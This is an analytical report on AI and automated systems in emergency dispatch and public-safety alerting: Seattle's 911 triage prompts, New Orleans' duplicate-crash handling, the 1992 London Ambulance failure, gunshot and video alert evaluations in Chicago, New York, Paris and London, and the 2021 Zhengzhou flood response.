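Dispatchers in Seattle can question the caller before they accept a prompt, but they may never find out if their decision was wrong. Fire chief Harold Scoggins told councillors in September 2026 that calls sent to the nurse line "are now out of our system". A dispatcher who accepts a bad prompt and never hears what happened to the patient has no reason to be more careful next time.

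### The public response in Seattle

When Beekman's investigation appeared in June 2026, the AI had been analysing live calls for two and a half years without notice to callers or a public review by the city. The department was paying about $260,000 a year for the AI but had no figures to share on whether it helped or harmed patients. Constantin (2026), in *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call*, also noted that nobody had assessed the technology under the city's surveillance ordinance.

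The city had examined its ordinary dispatch software much more closely. *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia and Jones, 2022), a report from the city auditor's office, reviewed the program that recommends which type of vehicle to send. The office had not reviewed the software that helps decide whether a patient should wait for a vehicle.

When The Seattle Times asked about the AI for its investigation, the department promised to be open about its use in future, and the mayor's office said it was developing rules for new uses and a way to reassess old ones. The August trial of the transcription app reflects some of this change, since crews tell patients about the app before starting it and patients can refuse. The suggested wording still needs work. It tells patients that their information will be stored only with their official medical record, but according to the same assessment,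 Corti stores and processes the data in its own cloud before deleting it.

Councillors questioned the department in September. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*, reports that Scoggins stressed that dispatchers were still in control, and officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the AI's effectiveness. In KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026), Scoggins also acknowledged a gap in oversight. Bob Kettle, chair of the council's public safety committee, wanted the city to track waits for nurse-ordered ambulances and consider time limits. AMR would have to agree, because it had signed a new five-year contract the year before.

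The 2019 memo became public in November, and experts called for the department to suspend the AI until it had completed a public evaluation. Suspension would be fairly easy. Dispatchers used the nurse line for more than a year before the live prompts, so they could return to that procedure, and ambulances would still go out as before. The main drawback would be extra demand on ambulances if dispatchers transferred fewer calls. A city that wanted to keep gathering evidence could hide the prompts from dispatchers but still record them, as in the Copenhagen study, and compare them with the dispatchers' unaided decisions.

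That comparison needs outcome data, some of which Seattle already has. University of Washington Department of Emergency Medicine's *Data system gives EMS leaders real-time insight into 911 response* (2026) describes a new link between dispatch data and patient care records. AMR and the city's hospitals use the same records software as the fire department, so an evaluator might be able to trace diverted patients who later travelled by ambulance or reached a hospital. Patients who gave up or died at home may leave no such record. The evaluator would have to find them through repeat 911 calls, death records or follow-up calls to a random sample of people who went to the nurse line. To address the memo's concerns, the evaluator should also compare error rates by accent, disability and race. Scoggins said the prompts draw on a caller's pace and tone as well as the words, and pace and tone can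 differ for people with a speech disability.

### Duplicate crash calls in New Orleans

In New Orleans, AI handles some emergency calls without a call-taker on the line. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) describes how the city's 911 agency corrected a report that AI would answer calls instead of people. The agency had used Carbyne's tool for about two years. The tool takes a call only when every human call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported.

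The software then checks whether the caller is reporting the same crash. If so, it can give the caller information about the response. If the caller has a different problem, it routes the call to a person. The agency also says it has safeguards so callers can reach a person when they need one.

A crash on a busy road can lead to dozens of calls. If 20 drivers each spend a minute reporting the same crash, they take up five call-takers for four minutes, and someone reporting a house fire has to wait. If the AI answers only when no call-taker is free, its callers would otherwise have been waiting in a queue.

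All the call-takers were busy when the AI answered, so a caller with a different emergency must still join the queue after spending time with the software, unless someone has just become free. The wait is longer if the caller loses their original place. The agency can avoid most of the harm by holding callers' places in the queue while they talk to the software, and by connecting them as soon as a call-taker is free.

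The 200-metre limit is also less narrow than it sounds. A circle of that radius covers

$$\pi\times 200^2\approx 126{,}000\ \text{m}^2,$$

or nearly 13 hectares, which in a dense neighbourhood includes hundreds of homes. One online commenter asked what would happen to a caller who pretends to order a pizza because an attacker is listening. Such a caller would reach the AI only if the attack happened near a known crash while every call-taker was busy. That should be rare, but it is the kind of call that software built to recognise crashes could easily mishandle.

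Correctly matching a call to an earlier one can also lose information. Suppose the first caller says that two cars have collided and nobody seems hurt, and the tenth sees smoke and a child in the back seat. The AI would be right to classify the tenth call as the same crash, but the dispatcher needs to hear about it and send a fire engine. An agency that measures only how well the software recognises duplicates would count this call as a success even if the dispatcher never heard about the smoke or the child.

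The agency's assurances, as TechSpot reports them, include no error rate. The agency could measure one fairly easily, because the AI handles only a narrow group of calls and 911 centres record them. Staff could listen to every call that ended without the caller reaching a person and count how many involved a different emergency or important new information about the known one. If they found no such calls among 300, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. Two years of use should have provided enough recordings for this review.

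### The London Ambulance failure of 1992

Software that assigns vehicles can do wider damage than a prompt or a filter, because one wrong assignment affects the next. The classic case happened in London, long before modern AI. The software followed fixed rules but depended on the same kind of live vehicle information that a city brain's dispatch system uses now.

Until October 1992, call-takers at the London Ambulance Service wrote the details of each emergency on a paper form. A conveyor belt carried the forms to a collection point, and staff called allocators, each responsible for one part of the city, chose an ambulance. On 26 October 1992, the service switched to a computer system for the whole city. The system tracked vehicles automatically, and crews pressed buttons to report that they had set off, arrived or become free. The software used this information to find the nearest suitable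 ambulance, and the designers wanted human allocators to handle only the harder cases.

The service launched the system with 81 known faults and without a full test under heavy load. The official inquiry by Don Page, Paul Williams and Dennis Boyd, published in 1993, found that over the first two days the computers did largely what the designers had intended and did not fail in a technical sense. But the design needed nearly perfect information about where every ambulance was and what it was doing.

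According to the inquiry into the collapse, radio blackspots and wrongly pressed buttons left the system with false positions and statuses for some ambulances. It therefore sent two vehicles to one incident, or a distant vehicle when a closer one was free. When a crew's report did not match the computer's records, the software produced an exception message, a warning that a person had to deal with. These warnings arrived faster than staff could clear them, and older ones scrolled off the top of the screen. The growing list also slowed the system.

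Delays then created more work. Patients rang again to ask where their ambulance was, which tied up the phone lines. Frustrated crews used the radio more, which made it harder for status reports to get through, and some may have stopped pressing the buttons in the right order. The computer's information about the city became less accurate, so it made more bad assignments.

A simple calculation helps explain why this kind of failure can come on so quickly. Suppose each error causes $r$ further errors, on average, before someone corrects it. When $r$ is less than 1, a single error eventually produces a total of

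$$1+r+r^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-r}$$

errors. The total is two if $r$ is 0.5 and ten if $r$ is 0.9. At 1 or above, errors multiply without limit. Nobody measured $r$ in London, but a busier day or slower corrections would both raise it. Staff who had coped with parts of the system for months could therefore lose control within hours.

An allocator who overrode one bad assignment would have helped one patient but not stopped this spiral. To stop it, the service had to correct the information behind the assignments or stop relying on it. On the afternoon of 27 October, it stopped relying on it. Call-takers still entered calls on the computer, but staff printed the details and telephoned the ambulance station nearest to each incident to find a crew. With extra people on every shift, this half-manual method worked reasonably well for eight days.

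At about 2 a.m. on 4 November, the server then ran out of memory and the system froze. A programmer had left in code that took up a little memory each time the system sent out a vehicle and never freed that memory. Restarting the system did not help, the backup server did not take over, and staff could not print the calls already in the system. They went back to paper, telephone and radio. Few calls come in at that hour, so the effects were small.

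Newspapers at the time linked the failure to 20 or 30 deaths. The inquiry reported that no coroner's court had attributed a death to a late ambulance. The death toll remains uncertain because it is often impossible to tell whether a patient would have lived if help had come sooner.

### Later outages

The same service had another failure early on New Year's Day 2017, one of its busiest nights of the year. Its dispatch software was down from about 12:30 a.m. until 5:15 a.m., and staff recorded calls with pen and paper. They had trained for this, and the service kept sending ambulances. Unlike in the 1992 crisis, the software had clearly broken down, so staff didn't have to work out whether its assignments could still be trusted before switching to paper.

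BT, the British telephone company, answers the country's 999 emergency calls and passes them to the police, fire and ambulance services. On 25 June 2023, an error in a file on one of its servers began to cut off calls and log operators out. According to a 2024 decision by the communications regulator Ofcom, BT's first attempt to switch to its backup system failed because the instructions were poor and the team did not know the procedure. The partial outage then became total. The second attempt worked, but the backup system struggled with the number of calls. Nearly 14,000 attempts to call 999 failed over ten and a half hours, and Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million.

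BT's fault occurred one step before dispatch, and neither it nor the London failures involved AI. They are still good evidence about fallbacks, because staff who lose a system face much the same problem whatever the cause. London's backup server in 1992 and BT's backup system in 2023 both did not work when staff first needed them.

### What staff need to dispatch by hand

A manual fallback needs current information from a source other than the failed system. Regular printouts are useful for open calls but go out of date quickly for vehicles. If 40 busy ambulances each change status four times an hour, a printout that is 15 minutes old misses about 40 changes, or an average of one per ambulance. Asking every crew over the radio, at 20 seconds each, would take more than 13 minutes. A city would do better to send vehicle positions to a simple second map on separate equipment and have crews confirm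 their status by radio as they finish each job.

Working by hand also takes more people. London received about 1,500 emergency calls a day in 1992, or roughly 62 an hour. If paper adds two minutes to each call, that is about 124 extra minutes of work every hour, so the centre needs at least two more people at an average time of day and more at the peak. It has to know who these people are and how quickly they can arrive. A centre that has cut staff because AI answers its non-emergency line may no longer have enough people.

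Someone on every shift needs the authority to order the switch away from automatic assignment without asking a senior manager. London's staff struggled for more than a day before the service stopped automatic assignment, partly because the system never clearly broke. Written limits would make the decision easier. A centre might switch if radio checks found that the map had the wrong position for three of ten ambulances, or if the list of unanswered warnings kept growing for 15 minutes. These numbers are illustrative, and each centre should set its own in drills.

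The drills have to include an actual switch to manual working, first on a quiet night and later at a busier hour. Reading the procedure aloud in a meeting would not have exposed BT's unclear instructions or a backup system too weak for the demand. Staff should also practise losing one function at a time, since a centre may need to turn off an AI that assigns vehicles but keep the call log running. Where a city brain turns traffic lights green for ambulances, the drill should check that it does so for the vehicle the dispatcher chose by hand.

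Returning to the computer too quickly can cause a second failure. The software has no record of calls that staff took on paper, so it may treat a busy ambulance as free or send another to a patient who already has one. Staff first need to enter every open call and confirm every vehicle's status. The software can then run in shadow mode while staff still assign the ambulances and a supervisor compares its choices with theirs. Automatic assignment should come back last, after the positions on the screen have matched the crews' radio reports through at least one busy period.

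## Evaluations of systems that flag public-order incidents

An automatic alert about a gunshot, a fight or an abandoned bag usually comes with only a place, a time and a recording. There is no caller to question, so somebody has to check whether anything happened. City watchdogs in Chicago and New York, an official committee in France and London's transport authority have examined such systems in use. The results of these evaluations depend heavily on how common each type of incident is.

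### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Suppose that software checks 100,000 short video clips a day and that 10 of them show a real incident. If its sensitivity is 90%, it flags 9 of the 10. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 100 of the 99,990 clips in which nothing happened. Its precision is therefore

$$\frac{9}{9+100}\approx 8.3\%.$$

Operators would see about 11 false alerts for every real one. The supplier could still truthfully advertise the software as 99.9% accurate, because it classifies nearly all uneventful clips correctly.

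Even if the software caught the tenth incident, precision would still be only about 9%. For half the alerts to be real, the supplier would have to cut the false-positive rate more than tenfold, to about 0.009%. But if 1,000 of the clips showed someone walking into a closed area, the same software would raise 900 true alerts and 99 false ones, a precision of 90%. High precision for a common event such as trespassing is therefore a poor predictor of precision for weapons.

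### Gunshot detection in Chicago and New York

ShotSpotter, a system from the Californian company SoundThinking, uses microphones spread across a neighbourhood. Software estimates where a bang came from by comparing when the sound reached each microphone. Company staff listen to the recording before the police receive an alert.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 alerts that sent officers out between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them and found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556, which is 9.1% of all alerts and 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. Even if every alert without a recorded outcome had led to such evidence, the share of all alerts would be 26%.

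The company's human reviewers had already classified the sounds in all of these alerts as probable gunfire, but they worked from the same recordings as the software rather than from independent evidence. The inspector general concluded that the data did not show ShotSpotter to be effective at producing evidence of gun crime. According to PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system*, the office also warned that poor police records were obstructing meaningful analysis. Chicago stopped using the system in September 2024.

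New York's auditors found similar results when they reviewed several months in 2022 and 2023. Smart Cities Dive reported that officers responded to 940 alerts in June 2023, of which only 13% matched confirmed shootings. In the best month, the figure was 20%. According to Joseph and Carrion (2024), in *New report shows NYPD responding to thousands of false alarms via ShotSpotter*, officers spent nearly 430 hours on alerts that June, or roughly half an hour on each. The two cities' rates are not directly comparable because Chicago counted evidence of any gun crime, while New York counted confirmed shootings.

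SoundThinking had still met its contract. According to the New York City Comptroller's June 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, the performance targets focused on avoiding missed shootings, which gave the company a reason to send doubtful alerts too.

The New York City comptroller, Brad Lander, later refused to register an extension of the contract. In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, his office objected that the extension broke procurement rules and that the police had not obtained the legal approvals for its changed terms. It also repeated the audit's finding that the contract included no penalty for false alerts. The refusal impeded the extension but was not a police decision to give up the technology.

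### What counts as a false alarm

SoundThinking says that the New York audit used the wrong measure. When officers find no evidence after an alert, the system may have mistaken another sound, such as a firework, for a gunshot, but the gunshot may also have been real. A revolver does not eject its cartridge cases, someone may pick up the cases from other guns, and a bullet that hits nobody may end up in a place where officers don't look.

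The evidence rate can't separate these explanations. Let $p$ be the share of alerts caused by real gunfire, and $e$ the chance that officers find evidence when the gunfire was real. If they never find any after a false alert, then

$$\text{share of alerts with evidence}=p\times e.$$

In Chicago, officers found evidence after 9.1% of alerts. If officers find evidence after half of all real shootings, only about 18% of the alerts were real. If they find it after one in ten, about 91% were real. The audit alone therefore does not show whether the detector is accurate.

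A police force could estimate $e$ by taking gunfire known from another source, such as street cameras, and checking how often officers found evidence at the scene. The estimate might be too high, because cameras tend to cover busy, well-lit streets where cartridge cases are easier to find, but it would still narrow the range a good deal.

But even if SoundThinking is right about the sounds, officers in both cities usually arrived to find nothing they could act on. A detector can be accurate without its alerts being useful, and a city needs both. The French evaluation came closest to measuring accuracy and usefulness separately.

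### Video alerts at the Paris Olympics

A French law of May 2023 allowed software to analyse live public camera feeds at large sporting, recreational and cultural events. The software was allowed to flag eight types of incident, including trespassing, dense crowds and abandoned objects, but not to use facial recognition. Four organisations tried it: the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris metro operator RATP and the city of Cannes.

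The independent Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) distinguishes technical false alarms, where the software is wrong, from operational ones, where it correctly detects something that nobody needs to know about, such as a maintenance worker in a closed tunnel. In the table, "correct" means that the software found what it was set to find, and "useful" means that the operator considered the alert relevant to its work.

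| Event | Operator and period | Alerts | Correct | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to a closed area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 1,222 (79%) | 11 |
| Dense crowd | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 305 (88%) | 1 |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 42 (22%) | 2 |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, Olympics | 270 | 102 (38%) | 21 |
| Dense crowd | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 359 (90%) | Not given by type |
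| Movement in the wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 21 (100%) | Not given by type |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 4 (57%) | Not given by type |
| Sudden crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 2 (100%) | Not given by type |

About three-quarters of the RATP's alerts were correct, but fewer than 1% were useful. The Paris police considered 55 of their 431 alerts (about 13%) useful. Each operator chose its own criteria, so the difference does not prove that the software worked better for the police.

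The software had the most trouble with abandoned objects. It mistook benches, puddles and reflections for luggage, and it flagged bags whose owners were sitting just outside the frame. Of the SNCF's 102 correct alerts, 81 were for cleaning equipment. More seriously, the software sometimes classified people sitting still, including homeless people, as objects.

The good results for crowds call for some caution, because operators often set the alert thresholds high to avoid bothering their staff and rarely checked unflagged video for incidents that these settings had missed. The RATP, for example, set the speed needed to trigger a crowd-movement alert so high that it received none during the Olympics.

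During the 12-day Cannes film festival, the system raised 37,194 alarms, an average of one about every 28 seconds for the single officer on duty. Staff processed 25,639 of the alarms, and none of those required an officer to go to the scene. The weapon detector reacted to outstretched arms and to people scratching their noses, and it missed some guns that police officers were carrying.

Cannes then chose better camera positions, raised the thresholds and worked more closely with its supplier. At the Christmas market, the system detected soldiers' rifles, which it had missed before. It also flagged a blunt katana that someone had won at a funfair, the only alert in any of the city's trials that led officers to check on the ground. The improvement is encouraging, but it took months of adjustment, and the software still flagged pushchairs and bag straps as weapons.

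Fire and fall detection performed worst. The software flagged car headlights and illuminated signs as fires, and in Cannes it once classified the pavement as a fallen person. The Paris police tested fall detection during setup but never used it in operation because it raised too many false alarms.

Very few alerts led to an intervention that would not have happened without the AI. The committee counted one such intervention for the Paris police, at a rowing venue, and four for the SNCF during the Games. Dumortier notes in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO* (2026) that both the committee and members of parliament concluded that the software had not contributed significantly to the Games' security.

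There were few interventions partly because thousands of police officers were already watching the Olympic venues. One AI camera pointed at a side entrance that officers were guarding in person. The software was more useful on an uninhabited island beside the rowing venue, which had no permanent patrol but which officers on bicycles could reach quickly. A city brain is more likely to operate in conditions like the island's, so the software may be more useful on an ordinary night than the few interventions suggest.

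### France extends the trial to 2030

The original trial ended in March 2025. The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) reports in a legal submission that the Constitutional Council struck down an early attempt to extend the trial because the extension was unrelated to the transport-security bill that contained it. A March 2026 law on the next Winter Olympics then authorised the trial until the end of 2027, according to an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale.

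A few months later the government proposed to continue until 2030. In June a parliamentary committee voted to delete the proposal after *Amendement n°CL318* (Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues, 2026) cited the evaluation against it. The government restored it with the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907*. In August the Constitutional Council upheld most of the resulting security law, RIPOST, which is now in force.

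The law also widens the trial beyond events. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) explains that police can now use the software around buildings and public places with a particular risk of terrorism or serious violence. Each permit lasts up to three months, and the authorities can renew it for as long as the threat persists. The group objects that this could make the surveillance almost permanent.

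Supporters of an extension had a reasonable argument, since the Sénat found the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the technology permanently or abandoning it, and several users blamed the rushed timetable. More time will help only if someone collects the data that the first trial lacked, especially on missed incidents. In September 2026, La Quadrature du Net was still asking whether the evaluation committee would continue.

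### The London Underground trial

Transport for London (TfL) tested a broader set of alerts at Willesden Green, a suburban station with few staff, from October 2022 to September 2023. TfL's review, *Smart Stations*, describes software that used the station's 20-year-old cameras to look for people on the track, weapons, wheelchairs, litter, fare evasion and many other things.

The system raised more than 44,000 alerts. It sent about 19,000 of them to station supervisors, around 55 a day, and automatically marked the other 25,000 as acknowledged. Supervisors acknowledged just over 60% of the alerts they received. If that percentage refers to the 19,000, they acknowledged only about a quarter of all alerts.

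TfL had understandable reasons for introducing automatic acknowledgement. Fare evasion alone produced over 26,000 alerts, sometimes more than 300 in a day, and TfL had agreed with the unions not to send these to station staff, who might face violence if they confronted someone. Some supervisors were responding to other alerts hours or even days late, which raised the average response time. TfL therefore set the system to acknowledge any alert left unanswered for an hour. This lowered the average without making anyone respond sooner. An auditor who saw these alerts logged as "acknowledged" might also wrongly assume that a person had looked at them.

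Supervisors could mark an alert as invalid, valid with action required, or valid with no action required. These options capture the French distinction between wrong and useless alerts, but TfL's review gives no totals for them, so precision cannot be calculated. The counts also include staff simulations. The six weapon alerts probably came from tests in which a police firearms officer carried a machete and a handgun through the closed station, since nobody reported a real weapon during the trial.

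TfL dropped several types of alert. It could not get the training data to detect aggression, so it set the software to look for raised arms instead. A threatened employee who couldn't reach a radio could also raise both arms to call for help. TfL turned off alerts for bicycles and e-scooters because the software confused them with permitted folding bikes and children's scooters. The litter detector was very accurate, but staff found it so annoying that TfL disabled it too.

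The system flagged parents and children as fare dodgers when they passed through a gate together. The team found the error by watching recordings and noticing a spike in alerts at school travel times, and TfL corrected it by excluding anyone shorter than the gate from the alerts. If the team had looked only at the total number of alerts, it could have mistaken the spike for a rise in crime.

The trial has ended, but other tests continue on London's transport network. ActonW3's *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms* describes a test of software that detects people or objects on the rails at Custom House station, and TfL's search for more sites. In 2026 the British Transport Police began testing facial recognition at London Bridge, according to City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests*. Facial recognition identifies individuals, so it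 is subject to separate legal limits.

### From an alert to a police stop

In the French trial, an operator had to look at the live picture before sending anyone. The software gave the type of event but did not mark the person or object on the screen. The RATP would have liked such a marker, but the SNCF preferred its staff to examine the whole picture without the software directing their attention. A city could satisfy both preferences by showing the marker only after the operator has recorded a first judgement.

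Paris police operators received only a two-hour training session on settings and logs. It included no specific teaching on civil liberties, which the police said every officer's basic training covered. The SNCF added a session on ethics on its own initiative.

Gunshot alerts are harder to check from a desk because there may be no camera nearby, so what officers hear on the way matters a great deal. Hearing "shots fired" prepares them to meet a gunman. It would be more accurate to tell them that a sensor detected a possible gunshot, that nobody has called to confirm it, and that officers find evidence after about one such alert in ten. They would still need to be careful, but they would have less reason to assume that the first person they meet is armed.

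An alert can also affect how the police treat people who had nothing to do with it. American police need reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, to stop someone. According to The Hill's *ShotSpotter technology does little stop gun crime*, Chicago's records linked 1,056 alerts directly to a stop, about 2% of the total. VICE's *Police Are Using Gunshot Detection Tech to Justify Stop and Frisks* reports that some officers cited an area's frequent alerts as part of their reason for stopping a person there.

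An alert from the same corner a minute earlier is relevant to justifying a stop, though it is weak evidence on its own. A history of alerts is much weaker evidence, because it includes earlier false alarms and partly reflects where the city put its microphones. Chicago had installed its microphones mainly in Black and Latino neighbourhoods. If past alerts can justify stops, the software's mistakes make residents of these neighbourhoods look more suspicious, and they have no way to correct the record.

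### How a wrongly flagged person would find out

People flagged by these systems usually wouldn't know it. If an operator dismisses the alert, the person never finds out, and little harm follows. If officers do approach someone, they may not mention the software.

The French trial shows how easily official records can omit the AI's role. After an alert from the software, the SNCF fined one person for entering a closed tunnel. The official record named the operator who saw the offence on camera but not the software that had alerted the operator. The Comité d'évaluation accepts the explanation that a human had established the offence. That may be enough to prove the trespass, but the person fined cannot question what led the police to watch.

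People in France could request footage of themselves but had no right to object to the analysis itself. Few made requests, and the SNCF received 11 and granted three. Some of the rest concerned stations outside the trial, and some lacked enough detail to find the person. Applicants had to supply details such as the time, the place and what they were wearing, and an employee then searched the video by hand. The RATP kept its recordings for only 24 hours, which is good for privacy but leaves nothing to request for someone who learns of an alert a week later.

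A city could solve much of this by requiring officers to log any alert that contributed to a stop or a fine, and to give the person the alert's reference number. It would then keep the recordings for those few alerts until the complaint deadline had passed, and delete the rest as usual.

### When an accurate alert does harm

Suppose 300 people hold a silent vigil in a square. The software correctly flags a dense crowd, and police arrive to film it and ask who organised it. Some participants stay home next time. An audit of the software would count the flag as a success, since precision and sensitivity measure only whether the crowd was there.

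How serious this is depends on what officials want from the alerts. In Hangzhou, where social stability counts heavily in officials' appraisals, a peaceful gathering could look like a problem in itself. French law allows the software only for preventing terrorism and serious threats to people's safety, but some Paris police officers told the evaluation committee that it might be more useful for keeping order at demonstrations, for example when a march suddenly changes direction. *Contre les violences urbaines, la police française expérimente une IA* (Blanvillain, October 2026) reported that French police were testing AI meant to anticipate riots and crowd movements.

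The purpose of London's trial changed quickly. TfL first promised to blur every face, but after six months it removed the blurring for suspected fare dodgers so that it could identify repeat offenders. Passengers who had accepted a safety system with blurred faces were now in a system designed to recognise some of them. TfL updated its privacy assessment before making the change, and it did not gather enough reports to build a case against anyone.

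The French committee found no sign that the cameras had either deterred people from moving around freely or encouraged them to do so. In a survey of 1,005 people, 81% supported AI that detects risky situations without identifying anyone, although 62% thought it would make general surveillance seem normal. The survey is good evidence that most people do not mind this use of AI, but weaker evidence about those with the most to lose, such as protesters and people who sleep in stations, because a sample of that size includes few of them.

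An accurate alert can also bring armed officers into a dangerous encounter. According to the Pulitzer Center, a ShotSpotter alert led to the encounter in which a Chicago police officer killed 13-year-old Adam Toledo in March 2021. The boy appeared to have been holding a gun shortly before, so the alert may well have been accurate. Better detection would not have prevented his death, but different instructions for officers responding to such alerts might have.

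### The public-safety case

The SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen video operators, so without software nobody sees most incidents as they happen. It also has to set up a security cordon around some 14,000 abandoned objects a year. Passengers would face fewer closures if software could find these objects sooner or help staff rule out harmless ones. The potential benefit is even greater for someone walking on the tracks at night, when few witnesses are around.

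In *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report's Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter*, Bratton, Morial and SoundThinking's chief executive, Clark (2024), make a similar case for gunshot detection. They point out that shootings in New York rose by 50% in one week of June 2024 compared with the year before, with 30 people hit, and urge officials to use every available tool. The city does need to reduce shootings, but these figures do not show that ShotSpotter meets that need, since New York already had it when shootings rose.

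The best argument for gunshot detection is that an alert may reach the police when nobody calls, or before anyone does. Goldenberg and colleagues studied shootings in Camden, New Jersey, and found that victims reached hospital sooner when ShotSpotter had detected the shots, which can matter to someone who is bleeding heavily. Doucette and colleagues compared 68 large American counties between 1999 and 2016 and found no significant effect on gun homicides, but they could have missed a small local benefit because a county is much larger than the area the microphones cover. The two studies support the claim that gunshot detection gets victims help faster, but do not yet show that it reduces deaths.

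In Paris, the RATP halved the time between an alert and its staff's response. This affected a small number of incidents, and the evaluation does not show whether the faster responses prevented any injuries.

How precise an alert has to be depends on what people do when it arrives. At Willesden Green, an alert about someone standing over the yellow line could lead to a loudspeaker announcement, which takes a few seconds and does no harm if the software was wrong. In the example of 100,000 clips, staff would receive 109 alerts a day. Looking at the video for 20 seconds each would take 36 minutes, a short time to spend finding nine real incidents. Sending an officer to every one for half an hour, as New York did with gunshot alerts, would take about 55 hours and bring police to 100 groups of people who had done nothing.

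## Incident records and the 2021 Zhengzhou flood

On 20 July 2021 a record rainstorm flooded Zhengzhou, a city of about 12 million people and the capital of Henan province in central China. The storm left 398 people dead or missing across the province, 380 of them in Zhengzhou. The city had two "smart" systems, one to monitor floods and one to watch a road tunnel where six people drowned. The city's weather bureau had issued its highest alert the night before.

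China's cabinet, the State Council, investigated the disaster in what Global Times' *Investigation report aimed at correcting mistakes behind Henan flood* (2022) calls the country's first comprehensive national inquiry into a natural disaster. The investigators consulted about 90,000 documents and questioned people more than 450 times, according to Zhengzhou Daily's interview about the findings, *国务院调查组相关负责人就河南郑州“7·20”特大暴雨灾害调查工作答记者问* (2022). Their work is strong evidence of who did what and when, but its assignment of blame is less independent, because the national weather administration belonged to the team that faulted city leaders for not acting on weather alerts.

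### Red alerts without closures

A red alert is the highest of four weather warning levels, and when one is issued, national guidance is to cancel gatherings and close schools and most businesses. The city separately sets an emergency response level, from IV (lowest) to I (highest), which determines what its departments must do.

The times below come from the investigators and three other sources. *Managing Extreme Rainfall and Flooding Events* (2023) is an academic case study of the city's response. Wang Jia, Liu Jiahong and colleagues (2026) reconstructed how the tunnel flooded, and Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, interviewed survivors of the metro disaster.

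| Time | Warning or event | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, 21:59 | First red alert | No closures |
| 20 July, about 08:00 | Two red alerts so far | An emergency notice, when most people were already at work or school |
| 10:30 | Leak at a reservoir, which called for Level I under the city's own plan | Level II at 11:00 |
| 13:00 to 15:00 | Most of the deaths in four hilly areas outside the main city | Still Level II |
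| 15:00 | More than 40 cm of water at a tunnel exit ramp | Tunnel closed at 16:16 |
| 16:01 | Fifth red alert | Level I at 16:30 |
| About 18:00 | Water enters a metro train | All trains suspended at 18:10 |

In the hilly areas, 251 people died or went missing, more than 90% of them between 13:00 and 15:00, according to the investigators. At least 226 people, about 60% of Zhengzhou's total, were therefore dead or missing before the city moved to Level I. If officials had followed their own plan when the reservoir leaked, the city would have moved to Level I two and a half hours before the worst period began.

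On 21 July 2021, before anyone knew the full death toll, Zhengzhou Daily's front page presented the same decisions as a rapid response in which the level rose three steps in five and a half hours.

Poor forecasting explains little of the delay. Zhang, Li and colleagues report in *A Review of Research on the Record-Breaking Precipitation Event in Henan Province* that every global forecasting model in operation missed the location and intensity of the heaviest rain. But the first local red alert predicted 100 mm of rain within three hours, which was enough to justify closing schools and underground roads.

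### Who could order a closure

The weather bureau could issue a red alert on its own, but it could not order schools and businesses to close. Caixin's *What the Deadly Zhengzhou Floods Teach Us* (2021) explains that an alert is only a reference for the public and government agencies, and that a binding order has to come from the government, usually through its flood-control headquarters. Caixin could find no rule in Zhengzhou that linked a red alert to such an order, and the investigators found that the city never issued a closure order.

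Responsibility within the government was also unclear. Zhengzhou had four separate headquarters for floods and related disasters, and one of these had four offices. At the critical time, the city's leaders were out visiting trouble spots, and some were stuck on the road. None was at the command centre, so no senior decision-maker would have been there to receive alerts, even from a perfect flood-monitoring system.

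The metro had a similar problem. Local rules allowed the operator to suspend trains in extreme weather, but several people in the metro system told Caixin that in practice the operator needed government approval to do so. The operator began closing some station entrances at 15:40 and kept the trains running for another two and a half hours. A witness interviewed by Sixth Tone photographed a collapsed flood wall at a rail yard at 17:02. Water from the yard then poured into the tunnel and trapped a train carrying hundreds of people, 14 of whom died.

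*Managing Extreme Rainfall and Flooding Events* contrasts Zhengzhou with Beijing, where the weather bureau needs the flood commanders' approval before publishing a warning. This ensures that the commanders know about the danger, but one unreachable official can delay the alarm. A safer rule would let the bureau publish at once and require the commanders, within a fixed time, to order closures or record why they did not.

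Residents had little chance to make up for the official delay. An internal version of one red alert included instructions to close schools and businesses, but the weather bureaus left these out of the public versions. Users of the social network Weibo reposted three of that morning's alerts only 11, 4 and 9 times. Caixin's *How Historic Rainfall Overwhelmed Zhengzhou* (2021) found that most companies kept their normal hours.

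### Whether the smart systems failed

The South China Morning Post's *China floods*, published about a week after the disaster, describes the two systems. An affiliate of a state-owned aerospace company installed the flood-monitoring system in December 2020. It was supposed to track water levels with sensors, analyse them alongside weather and river data, and notify the relevant departments. The tunnel system used cameras and sensors. A month before the flood, official media had reported that it could send danger alerts to phones.

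The newspaper could not establish whether the systems had failed to issue warnings or agencies had failed to act on them. It reported a death toll of 66 at that point. The Jamestown Foundation's *Historic Chinese Flooding Highlights Outstanding Infrastructure Problems* cites the same article for the claim that the projects "failed to work as expected". The claim is fair if it means that the projects did not protect residents, but the evidence does not show that the software broke down.

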